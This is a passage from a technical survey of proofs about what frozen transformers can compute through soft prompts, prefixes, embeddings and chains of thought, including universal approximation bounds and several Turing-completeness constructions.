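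The inputs have to lie on a sphere because attention compares vectors by their dot product, and a larger dot product is guaranteed to mean a shorter distance only when the vectors have equal length. For example, the vector $(1,0)$ has a dot product of 1 with itself but 3 with the distant vector $(3,3)$.

The theorem requires a sphere of dimension $m\ge8$, but the head works the same way on a circle. Suppose the target is the horizontal coordinate of a point on the unit circle, which is 0.866 at an angle of 30°. With control points at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and $\lambda=10$, the head puts 97.5% of its attention on the point at 0° and returns 0.975. With 36 control points and $\lambda=100$, it returns 0.862.

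None of this requires changing the weights. The three blocks of each prefix vector are zeros, $\lambda a_k$ and $b_k$. The input vector has $x$ in its first block and zeros in the other two. The frozen query and key weights compare the first block of the input with the second block of each prefix vector, and the frozen value weights read out the third block. A very large negative constant in the weights stops the input from attending to itself. The head's vectors have length $3(m+1)$, whatever the tolerance.

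In the proof, $b_k$ is $f(a_k)$, so the prefix is a list of example inputs with their correct outputs. The same head returns 1 everywhere if every $b_k$ is 1, and −1 everywhere if every $b_k$ is −1.

The word "pretrained" in the title is misleading because Petrov and colleagues construct the weights instead of training them. They state that pretraining on real data is unlikely to produce such weights.

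They also bound the length of the prefix. For targets with limited slope, a prefix of order

$$\left(\frac1\varepsilon\right)^{10+14m+4m^2}$$

is enough. With $m=8$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about $10^{378}$ vectors, ignoring constants. The exponent equals $(2m+5)(2m+2)$, and each factor comes from one step of the proof. The proof first smooths the target with a bump of sharpness $\lambda$, which has to grow like $(1/\varepsilon)^4$. It then replaces the smoothed function with a finite sum over cells of the sphere. The bump is so steep that the cells must be about $\varepsilon^{2m+5}$ wide, and the bound on the number of cells is that width to the power $-(2m+2)$.

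The bound is far higher than necessary. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the head returns roughly the value at the nearest control point, so for a target with slope at most 1 it is enough to have a control point within about 0.1 of every input. On an eight-dimensional sphere that takes about $10^8$ points, again ignoring constants. Since $\lambda$ is part of the prefix, we can make it as large as we like without changing the weights. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may not be tight and leave open whether prefixes inherently need more numbers than training does.

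### From one vector to a sequence

For a sequence of $T$ vectors, Petrov and colleagues use $T+2$ attention layers with one head each:

1. The first layer applies a function $\psi$, the same for every target, to each number in the input.
2. The second layer multiplies the results by different powers of $\tfrac13$ and adds them up, so that a single number $R$ encodes the whole sequence.
3. Each of the other $T$ layers looks up the output for one position from $R$, using its own list of examples.

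The first step of the proof has a gap because it treats $\psi$ as if it had a bounded slope. The values of $\psi$ lie in the Cantor set, which contains no interval, so $\psi$ has to jump. The output of an attention head changes continuously with its input, so no prefix can make the worst-case error small near a jump. The universality result probably still holds, because Kolmogorov's original theorem, on which the method is based, uses continuous inner functions. But that version needs more sums, and so presumably more layers or heads than the $T+2$ in the paper.

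The second step also requires very high numerical precision. A sequence of ten vectors with nine numbers each has 90 numbers, and the construction multiplies the last of them by $3^{-89}$, or about $3\times10^{-43}$. The later layers have to detect changes of that size in $R$, which is around 1, but ordinary 64-bit arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits.

Attention is not essential for this kind of universality. In his thesis, Petrov reports similar proofs for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a fixed-size summary of what they have read. He wrote a small programming language that compiles into the weights of a recurrent network, then used it to write programs that approximate a function described in the prompt. The prompt length is of order $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ for $d$ input numbers and a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, which is $10^9$ for nine numbers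 and a tolerance of 0.1. The proofs ignore rounding errors, which he considers a particularly pronounced problem for recurrent networks.

### What a prefix cannot change

Four months before publishing the universality result, Petrov, Torr and Bibi proved in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023) that a prefix cannot change how an attention head divides its attention among the tokens of the user's text. This seems to contradict the later result.

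The reason is the way softmax computes shares. Suppose a token gives shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three tokens of the text. A prefix adds new scores to the total but leaves the old scores alone. If the prefix takes half of the attention, the three shares become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, still in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. For a prefix of one vector $s$ that takes a share $\alpha$, the head's output changes from $t$ to

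$$(1-\alpha)\,t+\alpha\,W_V s.$$

The prefix can only pull the output towards the fixed vector $W_Vs$, whereas training the weights can make a token attend most to a word it used to ignore.

This holds within one layer. The shifted outputs go into the next layer as inputs and can change its attention, but Petrov and colleagues show that the change is limited. The prefix can raise or lower a token's score as a function of that token alone, but cannot introduce a new dependence on a pair of tokens. (This calculation leaves out the feed-forward layers.)

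They tested the limitation on small models. A transformer with one layer and one head learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Training all its weights further to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, whereas training only a prefix gave 0%. The attention patterns show why the prefix failed. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and a prefix could not reverse that.

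Prefixes worked well when the model already had the skill. A model trained on a mix of four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding 1 and adding 2) could not identify which one to perform, and a prefix for any one task raised its accuracy on that task to at least 90%. With a prefix, a larger model with 40 layers could also sort and then add 1, a combination absent from its training, with 93% accuracy. It reached only 1% on a task that requires counting how often each digit occurs.

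In a four-layer model, a small change to the feed-forward weights gave 92% accuracy on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trainable values stayed at 0%. The failure at counting was therefore not due to a lack of trainable values.

The two papers are consistent because the universal construction needs no new attention patterns within the text. A single input vector has no other tokens to attend to. For a sequence, the second layer mixes the tokens in the same way for every target, and all the information about the target comes from attention to the prefix. Petrov recalls that he first looked for two functions that could not both be obtained from the same transformer by changing the prompt, and turned to proving universality after this search failed.

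However, the method only works with suitable weights. If one of the frozen feed-forward layers multiplies everything by zero, no information about the input gets through, and no prefix can restore it. The universality theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but the sorting experiment shows that one trained model did not have them. Petrov leaves open whether models that companies have trained on large amounts of text have them.

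### A prompt that holds the whole table

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers*, kept the grid but needed only one attention layer with a single head. They proved that, for each tolerance, one transformer of this kind can approximate every sequence-to-sequence function whose slope is at most $C$ to within that tolerance in $L^p$, by changing only the soft prompt. Their proof uses the attention layer as a contextual mapping that covers the prompt and the query together, and the feed-forward layers as a lookup table.

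In their construction, inputs of $L$ tokens with $d$ numbers each need a soft prompt of at least

$$L\left(\frac{2C(dL)^{1/p}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dL}$$

vectors. This is the length of a complete table. The bracket is the number of grid steps along each side of the domain, so its power is the number of grid inputs, and each of those has an answer of $L$ tokens. For two tokens of one number each, with $C=1$, $p=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, there are 800 grid inputs and the prompt has 1,600 vectors. For eight tokens of four numbers each, it has about $4\times10^{66}$.

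The theorem shows only that a prompt of this length is enough, although the abstract presents the length as a lower bound. A shorter prompt might also work, because a vector with real-valued entries can hold more digits than the grid uses.

The network grows even faster than the prompt. With only two feed-forward layers, it needs on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^{d(L_p+L)}$ neurons, where $L_p$ is the length of the prompt. In the small example above, that is $10^{1602}$. It needs so many because the lookup has to cover every possible combination of a prompt and a query, and almost all of these combinations are useless. The network also depends on the tolerance, so it does not meet Petrov's definition.

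The head with control points avoids this problem because it finds the answer by comparing the query with each entry in the prompt, rather than by looking up the prompt itself. The same small set of weights can therefore use a list of any length.

### Random weights and a calculated prompt

The proofs so far rely on carefully chosen weights. Hsu and Lai avoid this with a random one-layer transformer, for which almost any weights work. It consists of a random embedding, a random single-head attention layer, and a random readout.

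They start from a standard statistical method, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. Given $n$ examples $x_i$ with noisy answers $y_i$, it estimates the target at $x$ by

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_{i} e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}\,y_i}{\sum_{i} e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}},$$

a weighted average in which nearby examples count most. The bandwidth $h$ sets how near "nearby" is. This has the same form as softmax attention, so it is enough to find one prompt vector for each example that produces the right score and the right value.

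With a single input number $x$, this takes only three linear equations. The frozen weights determine three vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$, such that a prompt vector $p$ receives the score $(a\cdot p)\,x+b\cdot p$ from the query and contributes the value $c\cdot p$. Suppose an example has $x_i=0.5$ and $y_i=2$, and $h=0.1$. We then need

$$a\cdot p=50,\qquad b\cdot p=-12.5,\qquad c\cdot p=2.$$

The score $50x-12.5$ equals $-(x-0.5)^2/0.02+50x^2$. The first term is the exponent in the estimator. The second is the same for every prompt vector, so softmax cancels it. The vector $p$ has 256 entries in most of the experiments, so the three equations have many solutions unless $a$, $b$ and $c$ are linearly dependent, which has probability zero for random weights. In general, there are two more equations than numbers in the input.

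The query also attends to itself, which the estimator does not account for. Adding a constant $\beta$ to the score of every prompt vector shrinks the query's own influence by a factor of about $e^{\beta}$.

The frozen transformer then predicts almost exactly as well as the estimator. For targets with Hölder exponent $\alpha$ on a surface of intrinsic dimension $k$, the expected squared error is of order $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+k)}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is both the number of examples and the length of the prompt. No method can achieve a better exponent when the answers are noisy. On the surface of an ordinary sphere, where $k=2$, quadrupling the prompt length roughly halves the squared error if $\alpha=1$. The guarantee bounds the average error over random examples and queries, so a particular query may get a much worse answer. In this respect it is weaker than Petrov's definition,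 which bounds the worst-case error.

The prompt vectors also have to be long. As the number of examples grows, $h$ has to shrink and $\beta$ has to grow, and both enter the equations for $p$. For the ordinary sphere, Hsu and Lai set $\beta$ to $1.5\sqrt n$ plus a term that depends on the weights. With 10,000 examples, this adds at least 150 to every score. A wider model can reach the same scores with shorter vectors, because each equation sums over more entries. But in a fully random model, more width also strengthens the query's attention to itself, so $\beta$ must rise to compensate. In Hsu and Lai's measurements, the longest prompt vector got shorter as width increased, then longer again.

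Hsu and Lai tested the method on a smooth function on the sphere, with ten random seeds. The calculated prompts gave almost the same errors as the estimator itself. When the attention weights were random but the embedding and readout were fixed, prompts found by gradient descent did slightly better than the calculated ones, so the construction is probably not the best possible. In the fully random version, the calculated prompts still worked well, but gradient descent learned nothing useful. They attribute this failure to attention scores too large for gradient descent to handle.

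This does not mean that random models can do what trained models do. The query is one vector, so the model never has to relate one word of a text to another, which prefixes could not make the sorting model do. The network also has no feed-forward layers, layer normalisation or residual connections. Adding such components usually makes a trainable network more capable, but Hsu and Lai note that this is not obvious when the weights are random and only the prompt can change.

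A user could not type these prompts, because each vector is the solution of equations that involve the model's weights. Researchers who study in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, usually fix the format of the examples instead, as pairs of inputs and outputs, and choose weights that can process them. Hsu and Lai cite a 2026 construction of this kind by Zhaiming Shen and colleagues, in which a frozen transformer computes the same estimator from the examples themselves. Such a transformer can learn any function in the class without a separate calculation for each target.

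There is some evidence that training can find such weights. Petrov cites a 2024 study in which transformers trained by gradient descent learned to answer a query with the label of its nearest neighbour among the examples. The head with control points does something close to this when $\lambda$ is large.

### An embedding matrix as a program

A frozen transformer can also be controlled through its embedding. Liu and colleagues compare this to a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine if its input includes a description of that machine. In their version, the embedding matrix $E$ is the description, and the attention weights stay fixed. For any target transformer of a given size, a suitable $E$ makes the frozen transformer reproduce the target's output exactly, for inputs of any length.

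In an attention-only transformer with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, information from a token reaches the output through one head in each layer, so there are $H^L$ routes. The construction gives each route its own block of numbers in the embedding, with the target's weights along that route already multiplied in. The frozen value matrices contain only zeros and ones, and each head passes on the blocks for routes through it. Other blocks hold the target's query and key weights, so the frozen heads also compute the same attention shares as the target.

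The number of blocks makes the model very wide. For $H\ge2$, heads of size $d$ and $d_{\text{in}}$ input numbers per token, the sufficient width is

$$m=\frac{2H(H^L-1)}{H-1}\,d+H^L d_{\text{in}}.$$

For imitating a small model with two heads, three layers, $d=28$ and $d_{\text{in}}=30$, this gives 1,024. For a model with 12 heads, 12 layers, $d=64$ and $d_{\text{in}}=768$, it gives about $8\times10^{15}$. With a single head there is one route, and the width grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

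Liu and colleagues also proved that the width must be at least $H^{L/2}$, even if each token is a single number. With 12 heads and 12 layers, this is about three million. The bound covers only methods that reproduce the target's attention shares layer by layer, so another method might need less width.

The transformer is also universal in this sense with probability 1, at the same width, if its frozen weights are drawn from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian. The result extends to residual connections and to some types of feed-forward layers. It does not extend to layer normalisation with a trained scale and offset, because a zero input makes $XE$ zero for every $E$. The frozen model then always returns the same output, while the target can return any output, depending on its offset.

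The work grew out of an experiment in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024), which found that training only the embedding and the final output layer of otherwise random transformers was enough for several non-trivial tasks. Liu and colleagues ran similar tests, comparing their zero-one weights, random weights and a fully trained transformer. The table shows accuracy on two tasks. Guessing would give 20% on the second.

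| Task and architecture | Zero-one weights | Random weights | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking whether brackets balance, attention only | 100% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Two-step lookup in a sequence, attention only | 33.2% | 30.5% | 51.8% |
| Two-step lookup, with residual connections and layer normalisation | 100% | 85.7% | 100% |

The experiments do not quite match the theory. In the theorem, only the embedding depends on the target, but in the experiments both the embedding and the output layer were trainable. The good results on the lookup task also needed layer normalisation, which the theorem excludes. In the attention-only setting, which the theorem covers, training fell far short on the lookup task, even though the theorem guarantees that suitable embeddings exist for any target transformer of that size.

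The embedding matrix in this construction can have more entries than the target model has weights. In the example with two heads and three layers, the target has six heads in total with four $28\times30$ matrices each, or 20,160 weights, while the embedding matrix has $30\times1{,}024=30{,}720$ entries.

### Real-valued prompts and typed text

The prompt or embedding now holds the information about the target, so the counting argument for weights applies to it too. A frozen model with a $B$-bit prompt can produce at most $2^B$ different functions of the query, however large the model is. The set of targets on 32 input numbers that we counted earlier takes at least $1.8\times10^{19}$ bits to cover with a worst-case error of 0.1. If each soft-prompt vector has 4,096 entries of 32 bits, the prompt needs at least $1.4\times10^{14}$ vectors.

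Soft prompts avoid this limit in theory only because a real number can have infinitely many digits. Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer in which a single soft vector can select any map from one input token to one output token. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens has $V^V$ such maps, and the vector has $V$ entries, each storing the output for one input token. A single typed token can select at most $V$ maps. With a vocabulary of 100,000, typed prompts need at least 100,000 tokens to cover every map, the same length as a list of all the outputs.

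Even in a trained model, soft vectors produce outputs that typed tokens do not. Petrov and colleagues tried each of the 32,000 tokens of the language model LLaMA-7B as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different continuations. When they varied one soft vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences, and their search was not exhaustive.

Typed prompts also limit the size of the vectors, since they can only use those in the model's embedding table. The constructions above need larger prompt vectors as the tolerance shrinks, because $\lambda$ or $\beta$ has to grow. A soft prompt can contain such vectors.

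Without positional encoding, a finite vocabulary can destroy universality completely. Consider a frozen model with one attention layer, in which a query $x$, a single number, attends only to a typed prompt. If the order of the prompt makes no difference, all that matters is the number of times $c_v$ that each token $v$ occurs, and the output is

$$\frac{\sum_{v=1}^{V} c_v\,u_v\,e^{k_v x}}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} c_v\,e^{k_v x}},$$

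where the frozen weights fix every $u_v$ and $k_v$. The numerator is a sum of at most $V$ exponentials, and such a sum changes sign at most $V-1$ times. (To prove this, divide by one of the exponentials and differentiate, which removes a term, and repeat.) With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the output changes sign at most 49 times. A sine wave with 51 humps changes sign 50 times, so the worst-case error is at least 1 for every prompt, however long.

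A soft prompt avoids this problem because each new vector can add a new exponential. Positional encoding has a similar effect because it gives the same token a different vector at each position, so a longer prompt can add new terms. Restricting prompts to typed text therefore does not rule out universality in principle. The set of possible texts is countable, but a countable set can still be dense, as the fractions are among the real numbers.

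Petrov and colleagues sketch how their result might carry over to text. For a sequence of length $T$, a prefix of $N$ vectors becomes a soft prompt of order $TN$ vectors, and each of these becomes a string of tokens that encodes its entries to the required precision. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a vector of 27 numbers at 10 bits each takes only about 17 tokens. But the frozen model needs weights that decode the tokens back into vectors, and it is unclear whether any model trained on ordinary text has them.

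The total length is a larger obstacle. Covering the set of targets with $1.8\times10^{19}$ bits takes at least $10^{18}$ typed tokens, and a context window of a million tokens holds only about 17 million bits.

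## Proofs of Turing-completeness: one model or a growing family

A typed prompt is too short to list the outputs of most functions, but it can hold a program that computes them, and a few lines of code can handle inputs of any length. Proofs that transformers are Turing-complete concern the ability to run programs. In most of these proofs, the weights stay fixed as inputs get longer, but the context window, numerical precision or number of layers must grow.

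### Turing machines and approximators

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. It has an endless tape divided into cells with one symbol each, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A fixed table lists, for each combination of state and symbol under the head, which symbol to write, which state to enter and which way to move the head.

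For example, a Turing machine with two working states, "even" and "odd", can decide whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. It reads the string from left to right, switches state at every 1, and stops at the first blank cell. The same six-entry table works for strings of any length. The ReLU network that computed the same function in the counting argument had one unit per bit, so longer strings need a bigger network.

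A function on strings is computable if some Turing machine computes it. A collection of networks is Turing-complete if, for every computable function, some member computes it on inputs of every length.

Universal approximation does not imply Turing-completeness, because the theorems about transformers fix the sequence length first, and the network can depend on that length. Even uncomputable functions can be approximated this way. Turing proved that no machine can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. But the correct answers for all programs of up to 1,000 characters form a finite table, and some transformer reproduces that table, although nobody has a general method for finding the entries.

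Turing-completeness does not imply universal approximation either. A Turing-complete class of transformers can still run every program on bits if we add a first layer that rounds every input number to 0 or 1. But each transformer then gives the same output for all inputs between 0 and ½, so its worst error on the target $f(x)=x$ is at least ¼.

### Three claims under one name

People use "transformers are Turing-complete" to mean three different things. In the table, $f$ is a computable function, $n$ is the input length, $M$ is a complete model (weights, window and precision) and $P$ is a prompt.

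| Claim | Order of the quantifiers |
|---|---|
| A model for each function and each input length | $\forall f\;\forall n\;\exists M$ |
| A model for each function, which works at every length | $\forall f\;\exists M\;\forall n$ |
| One model for every function and length, with the function described in the prompt | $\exists M\;\forall f\;\exists P\;\forall n$ |

Turing-completeness requires a single model that works at every input length. Constructing a separate model for each length is much easier, since each one only has to reproduce a finite table of inputs and outputs.

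If every computable function has a transformer that computes it at every length, then a single transformer can compute them all. The function that a universal Turing machine computes is itself computable, so a transformer that computes it at every length can run any program in its prompt. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether the same model handles every length.

### Rebuilding the tape from a record of moves

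An early proof for transformers came from Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, and the full construction is in Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic (2021), *Attention is Turing Complete*. For each Turing machine, they build a transformer that writes one vector per step, containing the machine's state and the symbol under its head. The transformer does not store the tape. It works out each new symbol from its record of earlier steps:

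1. A feed-forward network looks up the machine's table and finds the new state, the symbol to write and the direction of the move.
2. An attention layer averages all the moves so far, with 1 for a move right and −1 for a move left. After the moves right, right and left the average is ⅓, and three times ⅓ puts the head on cell 1.
3. Another attention layer finds the last step at which the head was on that cell and copies the symbol that the machine wrote there. If there was no such step, the cell is blank.

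The network has one encoder layer and three decoder layers. For a machine with 10 states and 4 symbols, each vector has 47 entries, and the same weights work for inputs of any length.

But the numbers inside the network need more digits as the position $i$ grows. The positional encoding contains $i$, $1/i$ and $1/i^2$, and the tape head's position appears as a fraction with $i$ in the denominator. Pérez and colleagues therefore assume that the network calculates with exact fractions. They also use hardmax, which lets a token attend to exactly one earlier step.

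Pérez and colleagues conclude that transformers with fixed precision are not Turing-complete. A positional encoding of fixed precision has only finitely many values, so it just adds symbols to the alphabet. Without positional encodings, their transformers respond only to the proportions of the symbols, so they give the same answer for "aabb" and "aaabbb" and cannot tell whether the number of a's is even.

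Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, needed far less precision. To simulate a machine that runs for $t$ steps on an input of $n$ tokens, with $t$ at most polynomial in $n$, their transformer needs a number of bits proportional to $\log(n+t)$. It is a decoder, like most language models, and writes one token for each step of the machine. These tokens form its chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer.

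Their main difficulty was matching positions. Two tokens may both refer to cell 3, but one has it as 3/10 and the other as 3/25, because they average over different numbers of tokens. Each token also has its own 1/10 or 1/25. Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its length, so

$$\left(\tfrac{3}{10},\tfrac{1}{10},-\tfrac{3}{10},-\tfrac{1}{10}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\left(\tfrac{3}{25},\tfrac{1}{25},-\tfrac{3}{25},-\tfrac{1}{25}\right)$$

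both become $(3,1,-3,-1)/\sqrt{20}$, and attention can recognise them as the same cell. The construction needs two changes to the usual decoder. The layers normalise only a selected part of each vector, and a token cannot attend to itself.

The length of the chain of thought determines what these transformers can do. If standard conjectures hold, a transformer that answers immediately cannot even simulate every finite automaton. With a chain of thought of polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time.

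The required precision grows only logarithmically, but the context window is a bigger problem because every token must be able to attend to the whole input and every earlier step. A machine that runs for a billion steps needs a window of a billion tokens. The lecture slides *Transformers and Turing Machines* (Chiang, Rawski and colleagues, 2024) call the bare statement that transformers are Turing-complete "too informal" and restate it as a theorem about decoders with hardmax-style attention, position embeddings and intermediate steps.

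### Scaling families and fixed systems

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that most of these proofs concern a scaling family, a series of models with longer windows or higher precision for longer inputs. They compare such a family to Boolean circuits. Each circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so a problem with inputs of every length needs a separate circuit for each length. The family can cover every length without any single circuit being universal.

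Cui and colleagues instead define a fixed system $(T,D,C)$. $T$ is one transformer with fixed weights, fixed precision and a window of $N$ tokens. $D$ is the decoding rule, which picks the next token from the probabilities that $T$ computes. $C$ is the context manager, which selects the tokens $T$ receives at each step, including when the text is longer than the window. If $C$ may run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete regardless of $T$. Cui and colleagues therefore study simple context managers, which can only move tokens around in strings and store a small, fixed amount of other information.

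In one common method, $T$ writes a summary when the window is nearly full, replaces the window's contents with it, and continues with the rest of the input. The system then remembers only what fits in the window, about 17 million bits for a million tokens. There are more strings of 20 million bits than possible window contents, so two different strings $x$ and $y$ must leave the same contents in the window. The system therefore gives the same answer for "$x$ then $x$" and "$y$ then $x$", and cannot check whether the two halves of a long text are equal. Cui and colleagues prove that a summarising system can do no more than a Turing machine with a constant amount of tape. Such a machine recognises only regular languages, the ones that a machine with finitely many states and no tape can recognise.

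In another method, the context manager keeps the entire text in a queue. At each step, $T$ reads the first $N$ tokens and generates a new one, and the context manager removes the first token and appends the new one to the end. The queue works like a circular tape and never becomes longer than the input. This system has exactly the power of a Turing machine whose tape length is proportional to the input length, even if $T$ sees only two tokens at a time.

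If the system may add two tokens per step, its queue can grow, and the system becomes Turing-complete. Cui and colleagues take this result from a 2024 paper by Schuurmans and colleagues, and also cite Schuurmans for the claim that a language model that can read and write external memory is Turing-complete.

In the proof for appending, the transformer only has to compute a function of two tokens, which a small lookup table could also do. The queue supplies the rest of the computational power. Cui and colleagues conclude that context management affects a system's power more than the transformer does. They are right about which functions a system can compute at every length, but a transformer with bad weights will still compute the wrong function under any context manager.

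### Proofs that promise a single model

In *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (2024), Qiu, Xu and colleagues proved that a single transformer of finite size can compute every computable function, on inputs of any length, when given a prompt chosen for that function. Unlike the soft prompts in the approximation theorems, these prompts consist of ordinary tokens from a finite alphabet.

The prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes, A and B, and seven kinds of instruction, such as "write 0 on tape A" and "if the cell on tape A is 1, go to instruction 3". For instance, five instructions are enough to flip the bit under the head:

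1. If the cell is 1, go to instruction 4.
2. Write 1.
3. Halt.
4. Write 0.
5. Halt.

The transformer executes the program one instruction at a time and records each step in its chain of thought. A program can be much shorter than a table of outputs, so the prompt stays the same length as the inputs get longer.

Qiu and colleagues use the same weights for every function and input length. But they assume exact arithmetic with hardmax, need on the order of $\log(n+t)$ bits, and let the transformer attend to everything it has written. In Cui and colleagues' terms, this is a scaling family with one set of weights.

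Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, kept both the weights and the precision constant. Their transformer has one layer and one attention head, and it uses its context window as a queue. Each token holds a tape symbol and a machine state. The head reads the symbol from the oldest token, the state comes from the newest, and the feed-forward network looks up the next token in the machine's transition table. That token enters the window and the oldest drops out.

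With this method, the window only has to be as long as the tape the machine uses, however many steps it takes. Li and Wang prove that transformers of constant precision and size with a window of order $s(n)$ can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with a tape of order $s(n)$. The simulation is slow, since the whole tape may have to pass through the window for a single step. Imitating a million steps on a tape of 1,000 cells can take about a billion tokens.

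The attention head finds the oldest token by its positional encoding, which has a special value at exactly the distance $s(n)-1$. A longer window requires moving that value, though Li and Wang point out that nothing else changes. The result is still a different model, because this transformer's window must be set in advance, whereas a Turing machine can use more tape as it runs. Pérez and colleagues note that there is no general way to tell beforehand how much memory a problem needs. We could start with a small window, then double it and restart whenever it proves too short, but then the restarting rule is part of the system and the window still has no limit.

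Cui and colleagues' appending system uses nearly the same queue but keeps it outside the transformer, so the transformer can stay fixed.

Li and Wang also suggest that such a transformer could simulate Levin's universal search, a procedure that tries all programs and solves a search problem as fast as the best algorithm, up to a constant factor. They write that this gives it, in principle, enough power for "a form of general reasoning ability". But the constant factor roughly doubles with each additional bit in the length of the best program, so for a program of 1,000 bits it is about $2^{1000}$.

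Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, worked with softmax and the rounding that real models use. This rounding would break constructions that rely on fractions like $1/i$, because 1/300 and 1/301, for example, round to the same value in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. They instead store positions as binary digits, in networks whose internal numbers are all −1, 0 or 1 before the conversion to softmax. They calculate that rounding to bfloat16 does no harm up to contexts of about $10^{38}$ tokens.

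Longer binary numbers take up more space, so the number of layers and their width grow with the logarithm of a limit on the machine's running time. Each limit has its own model. Raising the limit from a million steps to a trillion only doubles the depth, up to constants. If the transformer writes summaries and continues from them, the depth and width need to grow only with the logarithm of the tape length.

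The table shows what has to change in each construction as inputs or running times grow.

| Construction | What stays the same | What has to grow |
|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Weights | Window and precision, without limit |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Weights | Window like $n+t$, precision like $\log(n+t)$ |
| Qiu and colleagues | Weights, and the program in the prompt | Window to cover all steps, precision like $\log(n+t)$ |
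| Li and Wang | Weights and precision | Window like the tape length, with an adjusted positional encoding |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Precision, almost | Window, and layers and width like the logarithm of the limit |
| Appending system of Cui and colleagues | Transformer, window, precision and context manager | A queue outside the model, as long as the input |

Brösamle and Eckstein also trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by imitating a standard search algorithm, to see which of these resources matters in practice. On puzzles that took up to 16,384 tokens, six-layer models did badly and eight-layer models did well. Going from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference.

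After training only on puzzles that take up to 4,096 tokens, a larger model that wrote summaries solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which took between one and nine million tokens each. The search algorithm needs a small, fixed amount of memory however long it runs, so the constant space of a summarising system is enough.

### One changed token in a long text

Suppose instead that the context window has no limit and everything else about the transformer stays fixed. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* for standard transformers with softmax and rotary positional encoding. This common encoding method rotates query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position.

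Qiao and colleagues prove that no single transformer of fixed precision can do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, even with a chain of thought. In the sums 1+1, 1+1+1 and so on, every additional "+1" changes the answer. Rounding makes the positional encodings repeat after some distance and turns very small attention shares into zero, so the transformer cannot get all the sums right. The theorem covers every computable function whose value changes each time some piece of text is repeated once more. Li and Wang's construction avoids the problem by changing the positional encoding with the length.

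For transformers with unlimited precision, the argument concerns how much one token can matter. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two texts of $n$ tokens that differ in one token other than the last. For a transformer $F$ with $L$ layers, the outputs satisfy

$$\|F(x)-F(x')\|\le C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n},$$

where $C$ depends on the transformer but not on $n$. The reason is that softmax with bounded scores cannot concentrate on one token in a very long text. If all scores lie between −5 and 5, a single token can get up to 96% of the attention among 1,000 tokens, but only about 2% among a million and 0.002% among a billion. So after one layer the effect of the changed token is of order $1/n$. In the next layer, every later token carries a small trace of the change, and adding up $1/1+1/2+\dots+1/n$ gives roughly $\ln n$. Each further layer contributes another such factor. Qiao and colleagues also constructed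 transformers whose sensitivity really does shrink at this rate, so the bound is tight up to a constant.

Changing one digit in a long sum changes the correct answer, so the model must at some point write different tokens for the original and changed sums. Until then, the two texts it has processed differ in only one digit. If we require the model to score the right token above every other token by a fixed margin, it must fail on long enough inputs, even with a chain of thought.

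Without the margin, Qiao and colleagues prove a weaker result. If training draws the weights from a continuous probability distribution, and only a limited number of chains of thought count as acceptable for each input, then the trained transformer has zero probability of handling arithmetic of every length. It remains open whether some transformer with unlimited precision is Turing-complete in their setting without such conditions. The bound does not apply to the construction of Pérez and colleagues, because hardmax can put all the attention on one token in a text of any length.

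The bound is of little use for models of realistic size. For 33 layers, $(\ln n)^{32}/n$ rises until $n$ is about $8\times10^{13}$ and drops back below 1 only at about $10^{71}$ tokens, and $C$ may also be large. If real models lose details in texts of 100,000 tokens, the cause is more likely something other than the effect this bound describes.

### A transformer with memory and tools

Qiao and colleagues then proved that, for every Turing machine, some agent produces the same output on all inputs for which the machine halts, which the fixed transformer cannot do. The agent has a memory, a transformer that decides what to do next, another that carries out one step, and simple tools that copy text between the memory and the transformers. A loop repeats these actions until the decision transformer stops it. The transformers have fixed precision, and their size depends on the machine but not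 on the input.

The memory grows with the length of the input and the number of steps. The decision transformer reads all of it in every round, although it only has to check whether the machine has reached its final state. The agent therefore still needs a growing context window, unlike the fixed systems of Cui and colleagues. In each round the transformers write a short output whose length depends on the machine, not the input.

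The experiment used 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators and three language models, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GLM4.5-air. In the single-model condition, the model received the whole expression and had to answer in one response, which could include written reasoning. In the agent condition, the expression was stored in memory. In each round, the model picked the next operator, a tool fetched that operator and the two numbers beside it, the model computed the result, and another tool wrote it back. For 2+2×(5−1)+3, the first round gives 2+2×4+3. The tools did no arithmetic and gave no feedback on correctness.

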